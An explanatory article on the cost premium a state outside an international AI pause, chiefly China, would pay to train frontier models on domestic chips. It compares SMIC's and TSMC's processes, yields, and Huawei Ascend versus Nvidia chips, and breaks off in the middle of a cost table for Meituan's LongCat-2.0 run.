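# How much extra a state would pay to train frontier AI on inferior chips

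## What does it mean to pay extra to train AI on inferior chips?

Training a frontier model, one of the most capable AI systems of its day, takes tens of thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. Nearly all the best of those chips come from one supply chain, which depends on a few companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea. Governments that want to slow AI development, or to hold back a rival's, have therefore targeted the chips. But a state that cannot buy the best chips can still train on weaker ones if it has its own chip industry, paying more for the same amount of computation. The size of that extra cost, and whether the state would accept it, matter a great deal to anyone designing an international pause on AI.

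### A pause with one large holdout

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival, has drafted an agreement for such a pause. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, and a run's total measures the computation used to train the model. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴, so the limit is below what some existing models used. Members would also refuse to sell AI chips, or the machinery for making them, to countries outside the agreement. Scher and colleagues insist that every country has to stop, because any that continued would overtake the rest. They guess that if only America paused,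 the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

In MIRI's plan, China is a founding member. MIRI argues in a companion post that if China, the United States and its close allies all join, no outside country could realistically produce state-of-the-art AI hardware. That is probably right, so the hard case is one in which China doesn't join.

Current politics points towards the hard case. In September 2026 the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He proposed starting with his own company, then coordinating among democracies, and finally reaching a global arrangement, and said that pacing does not mean halting training. He also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment. China's commerce ministry answered that the essay proved an American pursuit of "technological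 hegemony", according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). A coalition cannot count on Beijing changing its position, although in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026), one of the two Carnegie Endowment analysts thinks that the refusal reflects geopolitics more than settled conviction, and that Beijing may move once Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

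Suppose the countries that control advanced chipmaking pause frontier training and deny chips to a state that refuses to join. That state loses the best chips but keeps the factories that make worse ones. Denying it chips then partly blocks its training and partly just makes training more expensive. The more the effect is only a higher cost, the less time the pause gains. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes a non-proliferation regime for advanced chips, acknowledges that the regime would itself encourage smuggling and home-grown supply chains.

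### What an AI chip does in training

A model is a very large collection of numbers. Training means repeatedly running data through the model, measuring the error and adjusting the numbers to reduce it. Almost all of this work is multiplication and addition, much of which can be done in parallel. An AI chip has many arithmetic units for this purpose, and engineers rate its speed in floating-point operations (FLOP) per second.

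The arithmetic units need a constant supply of data, which comes from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor. HBM is the most expensive part of an AI chip, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of it. When data arrive late, whether from memory or from another chip across the network, the arithmetic units sit idle. This lowers the chip's utilisation, the share of its theoretical speed that goes into useful training work.

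Rough arithmetic shows why utilisation matters as much as a chip's advertised speed. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that analysts use as a common yardstick ("H100-equivalents"), can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on 8-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, 2,000 of them would finish a run the size of DeepSeek-R1's in about a month. Epoch AI estimates that the Ascend 950DT, the newest AI chip from the Chinese company Huawei, has roughly half the H100's arithmetic speed, so the same month's work would take 4,000. If less mature software lowered utilisation to 30%, it would take more than 5,300. High utilisation is harder to maintain in larger runs, because the chips spend more of their time communicating.

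### Process nodes, and what a factory can do without EUV

Chipmakers print circuits onto thin discs of silicon called wafers. They shine ultraviolet light through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating, etch away the exposed pattern and repeat, in a sequence of hundreds of steps. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*, an introduction from a think tank, compares the mask to a custom stencil. Any step can introduce a defect. The yield is the share of chips that work.

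A process node is one generation of this manufacturing process. The labels ("7 nm", "3 nm") no longer correspond to any single measurement on the chip, so transistor density is a better guide. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimetre on the 3 nm-class process used for Nvidia's newest chips. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, fits about 113 million on its best process. Smaller transistors allow more arithmetic units on the same area of silicon and use less electricity per operation. Chips are designed for a particular node, so a holdout could not make Nvidia's designs at a factory that uses a different node without reworking them.

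The two manufacturers differ mainly in the light they use to print chips. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use a wavelength of 193 nm, while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm, which allows much finer features. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines. DUV machines can directly print features down to about 38 nm. A factory with only DUV machines can make smaller features by building up a pattern in several passes, called multipatterning, but the process is slow and exacting. The Washington think tank CSIS argues in *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* that production at the frontier requires high throughput as well as precision, and that only EUV combines the two.

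China cannot buy EUV machines. It has reportedly built a prototype and aims to make working chips in 2028, though 2030 is more realistic, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Builds EUV Prototype Using Older ASML Components, Eyes 2028 Chipmaking* (2025).

SMIC has nonetheless achieved a surprising amount with DUV. *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), published in June 2026 by the laboratory of the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, examines a Huawei phone processor made on SMIC's latest process, N+3. It finds N+3 slightly denser than TSMC's N6, an older process that does use EUV. The chip's finest wires repeat every 32.5 nm, which suggests quadruple patterning, whereas N6 needs only double patterning. According to the paper, the drawbacks for SMIC are "in complexity, efficiency and process control". *SMIC N+3 Confirmed*,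 from the competing laboratory TechInsights, is less favorable but compatible with this result. It places the process well short of TSMC's and Samsung's commercial 5 nm nodes, and Tom's Hardware quotes a TechInsights analyst predicting significant yield problems. For the rest of this decade, "inferior chips" in the Chinese case therefore most likely means chips of the 5 to 7 nm class, while rivals use chips at 3 nm and below.

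Figures from today's partly open market may understate what a real cut-off would cost a holdout. SMIC built N+3 largely with foreign machines, and Chinese chipmakers still buy DUV equipment in quantity. China accounted for about 16% of ASML's sales in the first half of 2026, Euronext reported. A pause coalition would presumably end that trade. The draft treaty published to accompany the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is stricter about chipmaking equipment than about chips, for fear that a member might build up a supply chain and then withdraw. A Chinese state-backed company has reportedly started making advanced DUV machines, according to Fortune (2026), but it is too early to know how well they would replace ASML's.

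### The cost premium

The quantity of interest is a ratio, the cost premium k:

k = cost of a given amount of useful training computation on the inferior chips ÷ its cost on the best chips sold at that time

If k = 3, the computation costs three times as much. A "50% premium" means k = 1.5. The cost includes the chips, spread over their working life, and the electricity, networking and buildings they need. Only useful computation counts, so a chip that looks cheap on paper can be expensive if it sits idle half the time.

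We measure k against the best chip on the market, which we assume the holdout cannot buy and which keeps improving. According to Epoch AI's figures, computation per dollar has doubled about every two and a half years. If a state's own chips didn't improve in that time, a k of 3 would rise to 6, even though its planned run would cost no more than before. This is a serious handicap for a state trying to keep up with the frontier, but it matters less during a pause. If the coalition has stopped training larger models, the holdout only has to reach a fixed amount of computation, and the cost of doing so falls as its own chips improve, even if k rises.

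The multiplier k applies only to the computing part of the cost of developing a model. Chips and computing time make up 54% to 62% of spending at the leading AI companies for which Epoch AI has a breakdown. If computing is 60% of spending and k = 3, the total cost rises by a factor of 2.2.

The price of a chip is a poor guide to k, though people often confuse the two. Nvidia's H100 cost six times as much at release as the company's 2016 flagship but performs seventeen times as much computation per dollar. Training a model on Huawei chips can cost more than training it on Nvidia chips, even if each Huawei chip is half the price.

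The premium doesn't measure how many chips a state can get. Even the richest American companies cannot currently buy all the chips they want, and new factories take years to build, as the Center for a New American Security notes in a report on the chip shortage (CNAS (2026)). A premium of 3 applies to chips that exist, and even a state with unlimited money might be unable to get another million by next spring. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei is on course to produce less than 4% of Nvidia's computing output in 2026, so the number of chips available may limit training well before their cost does.

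### Where "two to five times" comes from

A common starting assumption is that k is between two and five, but this is a guess based on several factors, some of which overlap, and not a measurement. TSMC's transistors are about twice as dense as SMIC's, which suggests a factor of two before counting any other disadvantages. On paper, Nvidia's current chip offers about 3.4 times the arithmetic per dollar of Huawei's, and adding something for weaker software and higher power bills makes five a reasonable upper end.

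Published estimates fall outside the range on both sides. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that training would cost Chinese laboratories roughly 50% more on Nvidia's older H200 than on its Blackwell generation (IFP), and about 20% more on a cluster of B30As, a cut-down Blackwell chip, than on one built from the full-strength B300 (IFP). Those premiums are for slightly worse Nvidia chips from TSMC's factories, which a pause coalition would not be selling. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote in 2020 that using older AI chips raised overall costs and delays at least tenfold and made frontier work "virtually impossible". Chinese laboratories have stayed fairly close to the frontier since then, but they have used a good deal of Nvidia hardware, some of it smuggled, so their record does not refute the claim. The premium depends heavily on how old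 the chips are. A k of 10 might change a government's mind, while a k of 1.2 would only be a nuisance, so it is worth estimating k for the chips a holdout would actually have.

### What it means to tolerate a premium

Saying that a state would "tolerate" k = 4 can mean that it can afford the extra cost, is willing to pay it, or is already paying it. These claims need different evidence. Comparing the bill with budgets and national income shows whether a state can afford it. Willingness to pay also depends on what the government believes it would get for the money and what it would have to give up. A state may therefore choose not to buy something it can afford, as Japan has chosen not to build a nuclear arsenal.

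The strongest evidence of how much extra a state would pay is what it has already paid, since this shows it was both able and willing. But past payment gives only a minimum, and in China's case even the minimum is unclear. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into the country by the end of 2025, around a third of its computing power. Because Chinese developers have not yet had to rely on domestic chips alone, what they pay now is only a partial guide to what they would pay if they had to.

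### Which states could be in this position

China is the main case because it has both a motive and chip factories. A state with no advanced chip industry could not make its own chips at any realistic price, so k on home-made chips has no meaningful value there. Saudi Arabia has the money for a large training programme but would have to buy the chips. MIRI cites North Korea as a precedent for defying a non-proliferation regime under heavy sanctions, but North Korea lacks both the money and the chip industry.

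Such states would depend on smuggled chips, on computing rented abroad, or on existing stocks that wear out and become obsolete. They would also depend on China, which could sell to other holdouts at whatever premium it chose if it stayed outside a pause and had chips to spare. If China joined the pause, they would have almost no one left to buy from.

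## Why does an older manufacturing process make training more expensive?

Training on Huawei's chips costs more than training on Nvidia's because Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, uses an older process, and because Huawei's designs, memory and software are weaker. Anyone planning a pause needs to know how much each of these adds to the cost. Chinese engineers can improve designs and software by themselves, and some of that improvement will come from practice alone. The limits of SMIC's DUV machines are much harder to get around, so a coalition can rely on the extra cost from the older process for longer than on the rest.

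We could isolate that share if one design team had the same kind of AI chip made at both SMIC and TSMC, with the same memory and software. Real products rarely allow this comparison. STEEL Team and colleagues report that Apple's low-power processor core does 20% more integer work than Huawei's fastest phone core while drawing 1 watt, compared with 4.5 watts for Huawei's. They attribute the gap to both SMIC's process and Huawei's core designs, but the figures don't separate the two effects.

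### Density, speed and power

Because SMIC's transistors are half as dense as TSMC's best, the same circuit takes up about twice the area. This doesn't necessarily double the circuit's cost, because wafers made on older processes are usually cheaper. *Defying Moore*, an article in Communications of the ACM, compiles estimates that a 3 nm wafer costs about 1.55 times as much as a 7 nm wafer, and that each 3 nm transistor costs only about 19% less than a 7 nm one. Smaller transistors used to be much cheaper than the ones they replaced, but most of that advantage has disappeared.

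A designer also can't make a chip twice as large, because manufacturers can make a single piece of silicon, or die, only up to about 850 mm², and leading AI chips are already close to that limit. A holdout has to join more dies in one package or buy more chips. Epoch AI expects the twofold density gap to last through 2030, since TSMC will keep improving its process too.

According to estimates compiled in *Defying Moore*, moving a circuit from 7 nm to 3 nm also reduces its power by about 30% and its switching delay by about 40%. Designers can't take full advantage of both, because a faster clock uses more power and the chip has to stay cool. SMIC's process may perform worse than its density suggests. When STEEL Team and colleagues took apart the Huawei phone chip, they found only one type of logic cell, with two fins (the ridges of silicon that carry current) per transistor. TSMC's comparable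 N6 process also offers a larger three-fin version, which carries more current, for circuits where speed matters most.

### The cost of doing without EUV

SMIC can't print its finest features directly, so it makes them by multiplying more widely spaced lines. It first prints lines at a spacing DUV can print, then coats their sides with a thin film and removes the original lines, leaving two thin walls in place of each. Repeating the process produces four walls for each original line. STEEL Team and colleagues infer that SMIC starts with lines 128 nm apart and ends up with fins 32 nm apart.

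Every round of patterning adds deposition and etching, and more aggressive patterning requires more masks. Each mask must line up with the layers beneath it, so more masks create more chances for error. The extra steps also take up time on expensive machines. If a wafer needs twice as much time on the machines that limit a factory's output, the factory produces half as many wafers, and each wafer has to cover twice as much of the cost of those machines.

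SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Huawei AI chip, while similar processes at TSMC take about three, according to JP Morgan estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). The longer wait slows learning, because engineers who wait eight months for finished chips get one or two chances a year to find a fault and check the repair, compared with four at TSMC. The cost of the wafer doesn't rise in proportion to the wait, since a wafer sitting in a queue costs little.

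Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) write in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that an older ASML machine, which some SMIC factories could still import, can make 7 nm-class chips and probably better ones if someone is willing to ignore or subsidise the poor throughput and yield. STEEL Team and colleagues estimate that SMIC's next process could be about 20% denser, but only if SMIC extends quadruple patterning to at least one more layer of wiring, which would require a larger subsidy.

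### Why large chips suffer most

Defects fall on a wafer more or less at random. With D defects per unit of area, a chip of area A has D × A defects on average. If a single defect ruins a chip, the yield is the probability of having none:

Y = exp(−D × A)

Epoch AI uses the example of a 137 mm² Huawei phone processor, assuming that 70% of the processors made work. This implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At the same defect density, 35% of 400 mm² chips would work, and only 12% of 800 mm² chips.

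The table compares this factory with a hypothetical mature one where 90% of the phone chips work. The last column shows how much more silicon the weaker factory uses for each working chip.

| Chip area | Yield, weaker factory | Yield, mature factory | Extra silicon per working chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 137 mm² | 70% | 90% | 1.3× |
| 400 mm² | 35% | 74% | 2.1× |
| 665 mm² | 18% | 60% | 3.4× |
| 800 mm² | 12% | 54% | 4.3× |

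A factory that is only slightly worse at making phone chips can be far worse at making AI chips. The obvious response is to make smaller dies. If engineers test 400 mm² dies before joining them in pairs, each working pair takes about a third as much silicon as one working 800 mm² die. Huawei seems to have moved to smaller dies for this reason. Its 2025 flagship AI chip used two dies of about 665 mm², and this year's uses two of about 400 mm².

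Smaller dies can also raise costs, because each one holds fewer arithmetic units and joining more of them creates more opportunities for failure during packaging. Epoch AI assumes in one estimate that a fifth of Huawei's packages fail. A failed package can waste good memory as well as good logic.

The formula also somewhat underestimates how many large chips are usable. Defects tend to cluster, so they hit fewer chips than they would if scattered randomly. AI chips also consist largely of identical blocks, so a designer can include spares and switch off the faulty ones. A factory with these defect rates could probably sell more than 12% of its largest AI chips, some of them at reduced performance.

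### Ten times the cost, or 1.45 times?

The two main estimates of the cost of using an older process differ by a factor of about seven. Khan and Mann published a tenfold figure at CSET in 2020, while *Defying Moore* finds that moving from 7 nm to 3 nm speeds up language-model work by at most 1.45 times.

The tenfold figure does not come from the cost of manufacturing the chips. In CSET's cost table, a large chip costs $238 to buy from the factory at 5 nm, $233 at 7 nm and only $331 at 16/12 nm. A 5 nm wafer costs 1.8 times as much as a 7 nm wafer ($16,988 against $9,346), but it also provides about 1.8 times as many chips, so the price per chip is nearly the same.

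Khan and Mann instead blame electricity, arguing that older chips use so much of it that they become unaffordable to run. This is plausible for very old chips, and their table goes back to 90 nm, a process from the early 2000s. A holdout restricted to factories that old might well face a tenfold premium, but SMIC is far more advanced. Electricity can't be the explanation for a gap of one or two generations, where power falls by only about 30%.

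*Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices* (Jones, 2020) finds that CSET's wafer prices are too low at 90 nm and too high at 5 nm, though by less than a factor of ten. CSET assumed the same ratio between equipment and other costs at every node, and wrote off about 25% of the capital each year, whereas TSMC depreciates equipment over five years and buildings over ten. Jones's company sells a competing cost model, but the criticism of the depreciation rate is easy to check and looks correct. If 5 nm wafers were cheaper than CSET estimated, older processes are at a greater disadvantage than the $233 and $238 figures suggest.

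The 1.45 figure comes from a simple model of where a chip spends its time. *Defying Moore* sorts operations into three groups according to whether arithmetic, memory bandwidth or latency (waiting that neither of the others explains) limits them. If each group takes up a share r of the running time on the old chip, and a new process speeds that group up by a factor s, the overall gain is

speedup = 1 ÷ (r_compute/s_compute + r_memory/s_memory + r_latency/s_latency)

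For language models, the article uses shares of 64% for arithmetic, 26% for memory and 10% for latency. A 3 nm chip has room for 6.7 times as much arithmetic as a 12 nm chip of the same size and runs about 2.2 times as fast, which makes arithmetic 14.5 times faster. But the calculation holds memory bandwidth fixed, so the 26% doesn't shrink and the total gain is only 2.9-fold. The same calculation gives a 2.0-fold gain for a 7 nm chip, so the 3 nm chip's gain is 1.45 times as large.

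To validate the model, the researchers predicted how much faster Nvidia's A100, a 7 nm chip, would be than the 12 nm V100. For BERT, an early language model, they predicted a speedup of 2.3 times and measured 2.1. The fit was worst for a recommendation system, with 1.8 predicted and 1.2 measured. The results support the formula reasonably well, but the researchers used the A100's actual memory bandwidth, which is about 1.7 times the V100's, so they didn't test the assumption that bandwidth stays fixed.

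Assuming the same memory bandwidth for both chips is only partly fair. Bandwidth depends mainly on the memory beside the processor, so a comparison meant to isolate the effect of the process should use the same memory for both. But the model uses memory suited to a 12 nm chip, and its 7 nm chip already spends about half its time waiting for data. Real designers add bandwidth as arithmetic gets faster. Nvidia, for example, went from 8 terabytes per second in its Blackwell generation to 22 in Rubin.

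In the same article, researchers trained BERT on a real A100 and found that arithmetic-limited operations took 73% of the time, memory-limited ones 17% and latency-limited ones 9%. With those shares, the formula gives a gain of about 2.6 from 7 nm to 3 nm. But the article assumes that density rises by a factor of 2.9 between those nodes, while the gap between SMIC and TSMC is closer to 2. Correcting for this lowers the gain to about 2.2 if the newer chip also runs at a faster clock, and to 1.7 if it doesn't. That range seems more realistic for training than 1.45, though BERT is tiny by current standards and the estimate covers a single chip, so it leaves out the time that large clusters spend communicating.

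*Defying Moore* also argues that good design can make up for an old process. It simulates a specialised 12 nm chip that trains models 2.2 times as fast as the A100 on average, and 1.1 times as fast as the 5 nm H100. Nobody has built this chip, and even in simulation it trained BERT more slowly than the H100. An expert whose remarks the National Academies published gives the general point some support, crediting most of the past decade's gains in AI chips to representing numbers with fewer bits rather than to smaller transistors. A holdout can copy that kind of improvement, but Nvidia can use it too and would still have the better process.

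### SMIC's wafer prices and yields

The wafer prices above are TSMC's. TSMC's older wafers are cheap because it makes them efficiently, on equipment it has often already paid off, but SMIC's are not cheap. By the most commonly quoted estimate, which appears in TrendForce's *SMIC Reported to Complete 5nm Chips by 2025* (2025), SMIC's 5 nm-class wafers cost up to 50% more than TSMC's and yield a third as many working chips. A Korean news story reposted on SemiWiki has similar numbers, with a yield of around 30%.

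These figures are weaker evidence than they look. TrendForce was repeating a report from the technology site Wccftech, which elsewhere links the 50% figure to a leaker on social media. The figures were also forecasts for a process that SMIC had not finished developing. A later rumour put the yield at 60–70%, which the same leaker dismissed as invented.

Estimates for actual AI chips on SMIC's 7 nm-class processes are somewhat better. Bloomberg reported yields of about 20% for the largest dies of Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, according to Tom's Hardware. Morgan Stanley expected 30% for Huawei's AI chips by the end of 2025, according to Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*. Both figures seem plausible under the yield formula. At Epoch AI's assumed defect density, a 665 mm² die would yield 18%. A 30% yield on that die would correspond to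 about 78% on the phone chip.

There is less evidence about N+3, the newest process. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) argues that N+3's yields will be too low to make it viable for large data-centre chips. Yet SMIC is using N+3 to make Huawei's current AI chip, and Huawei reportedly wants about 750,000 of one version this year. Both can be true, partly because Huawei has made its dies smaller and partly because TechInsights is judging commercial viability, whereas a state can keep buying chips made with a process that would bankrupt an ordinary company.

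Even an accurate wafer price might understate what the state pays. SMIC's gross margin fell from 22.6% to 19.2% in the year to the fourth quarter of 2025. The company blamed depreciation, while the Chinese outlet Sina blamed low 7 nm yields, according to TrendForce's *SMIC Posts Record $9.3B in 2025 Sales* (2026). If Sina is right, SMIC is absorbing some of the cost of failed chips instead of charging it all to Huawei.

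### How much of the premium comes from the process

If SMIC charges 50% more than TSMC's 5 nm price, its wafers cost about 1.2 times as much as TSMC's 3 nm wafers. SMIC's lower yields multiply this ratio by between 1.5 (if SMIC makes 400 mm² dies at 35% yield and TSMC makes 800 mm² dies at 54%) and 3 (the rumoured figure). Working silicon therefore costs roughly 1.8 to 3.6 times as much for the same area, or about 4 to 7 times as much per transistor.

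Silicon is a small part of the cost of training. The large chip in CSET's table costs less than $250 to buy from the factory, while leading AI chips sell for tens of thousands of dollars. Suppose, for illustration, that on the best chips, processor silicon makes up 5% of the cost of training computation, electricity 10%, and everything else 85%, including memory, packaging, networking, buildings and the chip company's profit. A holdout that needs 1.7 to 2.2 times as many chips then pays three to eight times as much for silicon, about 1.4 times as much for electricity, and 1.7 to 2.2 times as much for everything else. That makes k about 1.7 to 2.4.

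The result depends on the weights. Leaving out Nvidia's large profit margin would make silicon a bigger part of the total. With silicon at 20% and everything else at 70%, k would be between 1.9 and 3.3.

The older process alone probably makes training about twice as expensive, which is the bottom of the two-to-five-times range. The multiple could reach three if yields are as bad as rumoured and silicon is a larger part of the cost than it appears. It would reach four or five only if the holdout's chip designs, memory or software were also worse. A holdout that caught up in all of those but lacked EUV would still pay roughly double.

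## How large is the premium on the chips that exist today?

A single formula combines the manufacturing process with everything else that affects what a holdout pays, including the prices its chipmakers charge:

cost per useful FLOP = (cost of chip and system + energy over its life) ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × share of time running × life)

The system is the chip's share of the servers and network around it. Utilisation here covers only the time when training is progressing. The share of time running accounts for crashes, restarts and work repeated after a failure.

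The premium k is the ratio of two such costs. If both chips last equally long, and electricity costs little compared with hardware, the ratio simplifies to

k ≈ (holdout chip's price ÷ best chip's price) × (number of holdout chips that do the work of one best chip)

### Nvidia's B300 against Huawei's Ascend 950DT

Epoch AI puts Nvidia's B300 at 13.5 PFLOPS (13.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second) and about $40,000, and Huawei's Ascend 950DT at 2 PFLOPS and an assumed $20,000. The B300 therefore provides about 3.4 times as much speed per dollar, which is the gap mentioned earlier.

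Both speeds are for 4-bit numbers. Developers mostly train with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, because less precise numbers introduce errors. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) found no evidence that any leading company was training large models at the B300's full 4-bit speed. In 8-bit arithmetic, the B300 reaches 4.5 to 5 PFLOPS, depending on the system around it, and the 950DT reaches 1. The gap in performance per dollar then shrinks to a factor of about 2.3 to 2.5.

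These are still data-sheet speeds. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, Cunningham (2026) modelled how much training work each chip would deliver in a large cluster. He concluded that one GB300, the version of the B300 in Nvidia's 72-chip racks, does the work of eight to ten Ascends. With each Ascend at half the price of a GB300, k is 4 to 5.

A factor of about 2.5 of that comes from the hardware on paper. The remaining factor of 1.6 to 2 comes from Ascend clusters spending more time waiting for data, crashing and recovering. Cunningham assumes 30% utilisation, which Huawei reported for a well-tuned run on about 6,000 chips, and that the clusters are running 40% to 75% of the time. Some of the loss occurs on individual chips. Huawei's older 910C has 76% of the H100's 16-bit speed on paper, but McGuire reports in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that DeepSeek's researchers found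 it performed only 60% as well.

The "eight to ten" figure is uncertain. For a run the size of Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, Cunningham estimates that 50,000 950DTs would need 49 days, but could need as few as 33 or as many as 146. The same number of GB300s would need about five days. That range implies roughly 7 to 29 Ascends per GB300, or a k between 3 and 15 if an Ascend costs half as much as a GB300. The high end describes a cluster that runs poorly, and Chinese engineers should get better at running them. If they matched Nvidia's efficiency, k would fall to about 2.5 with no change to the chips.

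Epoch AI recounts that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. A failed run costs money and produces nothing, so k has no upper limit for a laboratory that can't get its cluster to work.

### What the chips cost

The $20,000 price was an assumption, because Huawei had not published one, and it now looks too low. In September 2026 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255) for a 950DT, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier. The sources blamed the increase on the cost of high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese chipmakers increasingly buy on the grey market for several times what buyers elsewhere pay.

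The B300's price is uncertain too. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) puts it at around $53,000. The table shows k for each combination of prices. The first results column assumes that Huawei's clusters run as efficiently as Nvidia's, and the other two use Cunningham's estimates.

| Price of a 950DT | Price of a B300 | 5 Ascends per B300 | 8 Ascends per B300 | 10 Ascends per B300 |
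|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $53,000 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| $20,000 | $40,000 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| $37,255 | $53,000 | 3.5 | 5.6 | 7.0 |
| $37,255 | $40,000 | 4.7 | 7.5 | 9.3 |

The choice of price affects k about as much as software and reliability do together, and Chinese chip prices are hard to determine. Reuters reports that the 950PR, a sister chip with cheaper memory, sold for about 60,000 yuan at the start of 2026, while Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* gives a price of 111,000 yuan for a card built around the same chip.

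Huawei's older chip may be the better buy for training. A 910C costs a little over 110,000 yuan (about $16,400), according to Reuters, and Cunningham applies the same eight-to-ten ratio to it. That gives a k of 3.3 to 4.1 against a $40,000 B300. But a holdout couldn't count on ordering more at that price. Epoch AI notes that analysts who took a 910C apart found processor dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Huawei will probably use up its stockpile of foreign memory this year.

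### Networks and electricity

The short formula leaves out the rest of the data centre. IFP has a simple way to include it, which produced its 20% premium for the B30A, a chip with half the B300's performance. It divides the cost of a B300 cluster into servers (71%), the network between them (19%) and energy (10%), and works out how much of each an equally powerful B30A cluster would need. IFP assumes 1.1 times as much spending on servers, twice as much on networking, because there are twice as many chips to connect, and 0.8 times as much on energy:

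k = 0.71 × 1.1 + 0.19 × 2 + 0.10 × 0.8 ≈ 1.24

The same method works for Huawei's chips. If nine Ascends replace one B300 and each costs half as much as a B300, servers cost 4.5 times as much and the network nine times as much. If energy costs 2.5 times as much, k is about 5.2, compared with 4.5 from the short formula. A network for slower chips might be cheaper per chip, but Huawei's designs need a lot of optical equipment. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) counts 6,912 optical transceivers in one 384-chip system.

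The 2.5 for energy comes from the same analysis. Patel and colleagues calculate that this 384-chip system, built from 910Cs, draws 4.1 times as much power as Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 rack and uses 2.5 times as much for each FLOP. That sounds like a serious handicap, but electricity is a small part of the bill. If it makes up a share e of the cost on the best chips, using 2.5 times as much adds 1.5 × e to k:

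- at 2% of the cost, it adds 3 percentage points
- at 6%, it adds 9 points
- at IFP's 10%, it adds 15 points

So power consumption alone would make training 3% to 15% more expensive, which is minor when the hardware makes it several times more expensive.

The 2.5 refers to theoretical speed, though. A chip waiting for data still draws power, so if Ascends reach only half the fraction of their theoretical speed that Nvidia's chips do, the energy used per useful FLOP could be up to five times as high. At a 10% share, that would add 40 points. This is probably too pessimistic for the newest chips. Cunningham estimates that when running finished models, the 950DT uses about as much energy per unit of output as the GB300, while the 910C uses about three times as much as the 950DT. Nobody has published a comparable measurement for training.

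### Costing a real run: LongCat-2.0

In June 2026 the Chinese delivery company Meituan announced a large language model that it had trained without Nvidia chips. The training run is the best public test of what it costs to train on inferior hardware, but Meituan has not published most of the figures needed to calculate that cost.

According to Meituan's *LongCat-2.0*, the model has 1.6 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) but uses only about 48 billion of them for each token, or fragment of text. Meituan trained it on more than 35 trillion tokens, entirely on "AI ASIC superpods", and never had to roll the run back to an earlier state. Meituan's technical blog, as quoted in eesel AI's *LongCat 2.0*, says the run used more than 50,000 chips, each with much less memory than the 80 gigabytes on Nvidia's H800.

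Meituan names no chip supplier, so analysts have had to infer which chips it used. eesel AI points out that Meituan's post doesn't call the chips Chinese. News reports such as TechRadar's *Chinese DoorDash rival smashes open source record with 1.6-trillion-parameter LLM* do call them Chinese, and are almost certainly correct. Cunningham concludes from the memory limit that they were Huawei 910Bs or something similar, with 64 gigabytes each. XYZ Labs' *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* reports a competing inference that they were 910Cs, which have 64 gigabytes on each of their two dies. Meituan grouped its machines into superpods of up to 48, which favours the 910C, because 48 eight-chip machines would hold 384 chips, the same number as Huawei's 910C system.

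The amount of computation is easier to estimate. Training takes about six FLOP per active parameter per token, so LongCat needed about 6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 10²⁵ FLOP. Cunningham divides this by what a 910B would deliver at 30% utilisation and gets 1.7 million chip-days, or about a month on 50,000 chips. That total implies the cluster was making progress about 60% of the time.

Cunningham says his figure is consistent with Meituan's account, but this is doubtful. Meituan gives the total as "millions of accelerator-hours", and 1.7 million chip-days is about 41 million hours. To finish in ten million hours, 910Bs would have had to average 74% of their peak speed, which is not believable. 910Cs would have had to average 37%, which would be excellent but possible. Either Meituan used "millions" loosely or its chips were faster than Cunningham thinks, in which case the run was cheaper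 than the estimate for 910Bs below.

The following table gives the cost of a run of this size on four different chips. It rests on these assumptions:

- Every chip trains in 16-bit arithmetic, because the 910 series has no native support for 8-bit floating-point numbers.
- Chips last four years, which IFP finds is about how long developers have used each generation for frontier training.
- Servers and networking add 60% to the price of the chips, roughly what IFP's figures imply for Nvidia clusters.
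- Huawei's chips run at 30% utilisation for 60% of the time. Nvidia's run at 40% for 90% of the time.
- Electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Including servers and cooling, a 910B draws 0.8 kilowatts, a 910C or H100 1.4, and a B300 2.1.

The 910B and H100 prices are from the chips' early years on the market, and the 910C price is from September 2026.

| Chip | Peak speed (10¹² FLOP per second) | Price | Useful share of peak | Chip-days | Cost of the run |
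|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei 910B | 376 | $16,000 | 18% | 1.7 million | $32 million |
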